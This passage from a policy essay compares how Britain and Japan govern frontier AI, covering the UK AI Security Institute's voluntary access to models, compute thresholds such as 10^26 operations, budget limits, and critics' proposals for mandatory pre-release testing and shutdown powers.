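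Ministers have been slower to state another reported reason, relations with Washington. Besides the Guardian's account of the 2025 delay, Constantin relays the newspaper's report that officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools. If that is right, the voluntary system itself discourages legislation, because legislating could put that access at risk.

For Japan, the panel and the government openly argued that existing law covered many risks and that heavy regulation could hold back innovation in a country that was already behind. A further reason is only an inference: a high threshold would have applied almost entirely to foreign companies. One of Japan's largest publicly documented models, LLM-jp-3 172B from a national research project, has 172 billion parameters and learned from about 2.1 trillion tokens:

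6 × (1.72 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2% of the 10^26 threshold. The government wanted American companies to invest in Japan and had little reason to single them out. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which may also have made a threshold less attractive. But the revocation cannot explain the panel's advice, because the panel had already published a draft with the same approach in December 2024.

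### Access without a legal duty

AISI has achieved a good deal without legal powers. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, it has more than 100 technical specialists and in October 2026 was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Constantin reports that it also found two OpenAI tools could defeat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Because no statute defines which models AISI may examine, it can choose a small model that looks dangerous and ignore a large one that does not. A regulator with a fixed threshold would need new rules to do this. AISI can also change its tests as soon as they become too easy, and it does not need the developer's permission to examine models with published weights, such as Kimi K3.

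Access to closed models is less secure. In August 2025 Time reported that Google had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public. Fourteen months later AISI was testing a newer Google model. No British law had changed in between, so access depended on the company's choices and the government's persuasion. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" before release, which suggests that continued access was in doubt. The voluntary US review gives Washington a say in which partners see a model early, so AISI's access may now depend on the US government's decisions as well as the companies'.

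The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The last problem is the most serious because AISI could find that a model's safeguards fail and the company could still release it. A right to test would not solve this unless somebody also had the power to delay the release.

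AISI's budget also limits it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of over £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). If the law required AISI to test every advanced model, either AISI would need more staff or the law would need a threshold high enough to cover only a small number of models.

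### What critics propose

Metreweli wants developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, including models with published weights. Metreweli compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Release would trigger the access, so the proposal would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It would also still need to define "advanced".

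The Commons committee went further, identifying ten gaps that include weak controls on training and internal use and a lack of powers to obtain access to models and stop their deployment. It wants definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, which suggests a capability criterion. It treats irreversible release as a separate problem, so publishing a model's weights could itself bring stronger duties. Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Such powers need no threshold set in advance, but officials would have to learn of the danger in time and be able to gain access to the machines, which may be abroad.

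The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answers the objection about foreign developers by saying Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Ministers prefer an international agreement and plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with common technical standards and independent verification. According to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of domestic protections before the negotiations end.

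Some Japanese critics want rules based on what a company does with AI. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, for example, has called for changes to copyright and other laws to stop AI services from using articles without permission. Such rules would apply to any service that broke them, however small its model. The governing party's 2024 outline is more relevant to catastrophic risks, but it would need a numerical threshold for scale. A threshold of 10^25 operations would exclude LLM-jp-3 172B, which used less than a quarter of that amount, and still cover many of the leading foreign models.
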